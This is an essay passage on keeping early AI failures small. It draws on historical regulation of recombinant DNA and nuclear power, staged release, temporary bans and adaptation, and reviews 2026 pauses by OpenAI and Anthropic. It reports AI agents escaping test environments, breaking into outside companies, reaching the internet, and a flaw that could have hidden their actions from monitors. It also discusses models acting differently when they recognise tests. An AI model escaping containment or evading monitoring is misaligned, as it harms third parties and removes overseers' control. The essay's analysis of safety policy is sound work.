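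Developers would also need to know whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. They could compare its behaviour in tests it recognises and tests it does not, if they could reliably tell them apart. Studying the model's internal workings might make that possible. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay hoped that such research could turn a critical failure into an ordinary one by catching it early, but another replied that a company might find the problem and carry on because a rival was catching up. Finding a problem does not guarantee that anyone will stop in time, as OpenAI had noticed its agents' messages well before the break-in.

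None of these experiments can include a real opportunity to take over the world. But they could show how quickly predictions get worse as the difference between two models grows, and so how much a new model can differ from earlier ones before developers' experience stops being a useful guide.

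## How can trials be kept small enough to survive?

Even when developers can't tell how closely a new AI model resembles earlier ones, they can try to limit the harm its first failures do. In *Averting Catastrophe*, the political scientists Morone and Woodhouse (1988) examined how people had done this with older technologies, and why risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States despite some close calls. They studied toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, ozone depletion and global warming. They expected to find that regulators had done a poor job, and were surprised by how sensible the regulators' methods were.

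Regulators usually began by guarding against the worst outcome, and leaned towards caution when they were unsure how bad it could be. They tested some risks deliberately instead of waiting for accidents, set priorities among the rest, and learned from the errors that happened anyway. As they learned more, they could tighten or relax the first precautions. Morone and Woodhouse concluded that when trial and error is too dangerous, people should change the conditions until it is safe, because calculation alone can't replace it.

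### A weakened bacterium

Their best example is recombinant DNA research, in which biologists splice DNA from one organism into another. In the 1970s some scientists feared that an altered bacterium would escape and start an epidemic. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, at first banned six kinds of experiment, including the deliberate release of altered organisms outdoors. The most hazardous of the permitted experiments required airlocks and equipment for decontaminating the air.

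The NIH also required biological containment. Researchers had to use approved bacteria, usually a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* too weak to survive outside the lab. The two barriers were unlikely to fail together, because a broken airlock would not make the bacteria any better at surviving outside.

Scientists then tested the danger directly. Volunteers swallowed up to ten billion of the bacteria, which all died within days. In a worst-case experiment, researchers put a virus's DNA into the bacteria and gave them to mice. Only one of 13 combinations made mice ill, and it did so much less often than the virus itself. Critics objected that even this one was a new route for disease, but the results reassured most experts. By spring 1982 the NIH had lifted all the bans and relaxed most of the other rules.

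Morone and Woodhouse think this worked so well because scientists could contain the danger and test it. Nobody could do either with the meltdown of a large reactor.

### Where the system was weak

They judged learning from experience to be the least developed strategy, because regulators tended to wait for errors instead of preparing to notice them. Priorities were also haphazard. In one set of estimates they cite, saving a life cost $140,000 through highway safety programmes and $3 billion through a device for removing hydrogen from reactors.

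Regulators had overlooked some dangers almost entirely. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed at least two thousand people. Managers had switched off the unit that cooled the storage tank, and the equipment for burning off escaping gas was under repair. Morone and Woodhouse wrote that it should not have taken a catastrophe to draw attention to such a large category of hazard.

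Morone and Woodhouse's evidence can't rule out luck, because it covers only five technologies in one country over a few decades. The ozone case shows both the value of caution and its limits. In 1978 the United States banned most aerosol sprays that used fluorocarbons on the basis of a theory, before anyone had measured damage to the ozone layer. Few other countries did the same, and world releases of ozone-depleting chemicals later returned to their earlier peak. Morone and Woodhouse thought the damage might be smaller than scientists had first feared, but in 1985 British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica that no model had predicted.

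### Small releases and closed tests

A company can release a product to a few users and look for problems before adding more, as CrowdStrike began doing with its rule files after its outage. This limits harm only if faults appear before the release grows large. If a company starts with 1,000 users and doubles the number every week, a fault that appears in the first week reaches 1,000 people, but one that takes ten weeks to appear reaches about a million. Persuasive evidence against DDT took some 25 years to accumulate, and no company would spread a release over that many years. A small release also does not contain a harm that spreads by itself.

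Staged release also works less well when many companies can build the same thing, because one careful developer can't control how quickly the others release theirs. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than was used to train GPT-3.

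Developers can also isolate a model while they test it, but isolation failed repeatedly in 2026. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins at outside companies by models from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta blamed a misconfiguration that let its model reach the internet during a security test. Google's model broke into three companies in May, in one case by guessing passwords.

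During a pause in September, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments. According to the company's account, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the agents found unknown software flaws, escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, though a more difficult route may exist.

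AI developers have no good equivalent of the feeble bacterium. The barriers and monitors around a model are software, so a model that is good at attacking software may defeat both. METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

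### Diversity and withdrawal

If 1,000 companies divide equally among ten AI models instead of all sharing one, a flaw in one model affects only 100 of them, and the other 900 can keep working. There may be more incidents, because each model has its own flaws, but each incident will be smaller.

The disadvantage of varied designs is that lessons spread less easily. Morone and Woodhouse found that American reactors differed so much that what engineers learned from one often did not apply to the next. France, with more uniform reactors, could apply a lesson more widely, but a design fault would also have affected more of its plants.

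Systems may be less diverse than they look. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that several popular kinds of web software use. According to The Straits Times, attackers could have used the flaw to run their own programs on affected systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but had not released a new version. A company could have switched from one of these web programs to another and still had the same flaw.

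Operators can also shut down or withdraw a system, which works when the harm continues only while the system runs. This gets harder as people come to depend on the system. If a hospital no longer has staff who can do a task without AI, switching the AI off may hurt patients. The hospital can prevent this by having staff practise the old method, but it has to pay for that practice every year, even when nothing goes wrong.

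### Temporary bans with experiments

Industries can also become politically hard to restrict. In *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, the legal scholar Matthew Wansley explains that American agencies need a lot of evidence to make a rule that will survive in court. While they wait for it, the new industry grows and gains the power to resist them.

Wansley would let agencies ban a risky new technology temporarily, except in experiments they organise to learn about its dangers. When the experiments ended, an agency would have to start making a permanent rule or lift the ban. He applies the idea to fracking, e-cigarettes and self-driving cars. The early restrictions on recombinant DNA worked similarly.

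He accepts that randomised experiments may be impossible or unethical when the risk is catastrophic. Some harms also take decades to appear, so a temporary ban that lasted until the results came in would last for decades. Governments could ban the largest AI training runs while researchers experimented on smaller models, but they would still have to judge whether the results applied to larger ones.

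### Making society harder to hurt

Bernardi and colleagues argue that society needs to adapt to AI systems as well as control them. They divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy, which they illustrate with a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails and steal a company's secrets. To avoid the attack, the company can make its employees' contact details harder to find. To defend against it, the company can train staff to recognise such emails and require a second person to approve access to sensitive files. As a remedy, it can keep false documents among the real ones, so whoever buys the stolen files can't rely on them.

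These measures work no matter who built the criminal's model. They also avoid a drawback of limiting what AI can do. Keeping virology out of a model so that it can't help someone make a biological weapon also prevents it from helping a scientist fight a disease. But adaptation has limits too, since a remedy is useful only if people survive the initial harm.

Companies have little reason to pay for enough of this preparation, because most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose a standby team costs a company $10 million and would prevent $50 million of expected harm, only $5 million of which would fall on the company. Funding the team would leave society $40 million better off but the company $5 million worse off. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing failures and include little about how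 organisations would respond together if prevention failed.

Uncertainty makes cooperation even harder. In experiments where players had to contribute money to prevent a shared disaster, contributions collapsed when the players didn't know how much would be enough.

Mengesha proposes a public registry of response plans. An independent panel would choose scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's computers but can't improve itself. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each record what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would use. Some might have to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act. The registry could expose conflicts before a crisis, for example if a hospital's plan relied on a cloud provider whose own plan was to shut down. But a company could avoid ever acting by setting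 its threshold for action too high, so the registry's value would depend on officials who could challenge the plans.

### What AI companies held back in 2026

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company also held back its largest planned run while it studied smaller ones. It stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools on its research computers, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. Its new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covered.

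On 20 September, an agent reached the internet and OpenAI paused training again. It resumed training on 1 October and barred its models from the internet. Meanwhile, it halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had stopped releasing new frontier models to the public. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had also postponed the start of its next model's training from November to January and would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on more capable ones.

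| Step | What it limited | What could continue | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Training before defences were ready | Smaller training runs and tests | Little beyond OpenAI's own account |
| OpenAI's September pause | Agents' chances to reach outside systems | Tests of its defences | METR and Redwood found weaknesses but had not verified the repairs |
| GPT-6.1 Astra's halted release | The number of people who could use or misuse it | Use inside OpenAI | Whether the public could get it |
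| Anthropic's training delay | How soon the next generation would exist | Smaller-scale research | Mostly Anthropic's word, though METR had agreed to evaluate its models and safety practices |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | New models' work on their successors | Research with older models | The same |

Anyone can see that a model is not on sale, but outsiders need access to a company's records to confirm that it has stopped training one. Companies don't always volunteer such information. Google disclosed its model's break-ins in September, four months after they happened, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them.

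The 14-day wait is short compared with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei himself recommends, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) describes the longer wait as his suggestion for a law. If each model took 90 days to develop its successor, a 14-day wait would cut the pace from about 4 generations a year to 3.5, and a 60-day wait would cut it to 2.4. But if models became able to develop their successors in 14 days, the 14-day wait would cut the pace from 26 generations a year to 13. The wait would therefore slow development most in the runaway situation that worries Amodei, unless older models could do nearly the same work in the meantime.

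The companies took these steps voluntarily and can reverse them. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, and Amodei called the delays costly. UNN reports that he would extend the training delay if the company had not made enough progress on safety by January, but Anthropic itself would decide whether the progress was enough.

A stricter rule could require a safety case before any large training run. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. Mengesha notes that AI companies' own policies already call for such documents. OpenAI had a similar purpose when it put its largest run on hold in August to get more evidence from smaller runs first. If an outside body had to accept the argument, the company could no longer decide alone when to proceed. But a safety case covers only the dangers its writers have thought of, which is much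 the same problem Häfele saw with reactors. A safety case for OpenAI's tests in July, for example, might well have relied on the agents being isolated.

### The price of smaller trials

Wildavsky would raise the serious objection that restricting trials also delays safety improvements and leaves people exposed to existing dangers in the meantime. Wansley makes the related point that a rule banning technologies until someone proves them safe is unclear when a technology creates some risks and reduces others. If self-driving cars could prevent a tenth of American road deaths, delaying them by a year would mean about 3,700 more deaths. Nobody would know which people the cars would have saved, so the delay would look safer than it was.

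Restrictions on AI have this drawback too. OpenAI's agents found the flaw in Brotli because the company let them attack real software. Its August restrictions probably delayed some safety research, since OpenAI said it was giving that research priority in the move to more secure systems.

A long ban on self-driving cars is hard to justify, because the harm from even the worst crash is bounded and a small trial can show whether the cars are safer than human drivers.

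Simple arithmetic seems to justify almost any delay when a harm might be irrecoverable. Suppose that holding back a model for six weeks slows medical research and causes 1,000 deaths. If the model might kill all eight billion people, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers that chance by more than one in eight million. Nobody can estimate a probability that precisely. The same calculation could justify one delay after another, against any danger someone could imagine, as Wildavsky feared.

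A better test is whether evidence supports the steps that would lead to an irrecoverable loss, and whether people will use the delay to make that loss less likely. The restrictions on recombinant DNA did well on the second point, because scientists ran experiments that could have led the NIH to tighten or relax its rules. Anthropic also used its six weeks to move staff to safety work and, according to UNN, to repair more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems.

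A company that waits while its rivals catch up gives up the benefits and may not reduce the danger. Amodei rejects a general halt partly because he thinks authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. His argument is strong against a pause that only some developers observe, but weaker against one that all of them observe and can verify. Verification would require much more access to each other's training than any of these companies has described.
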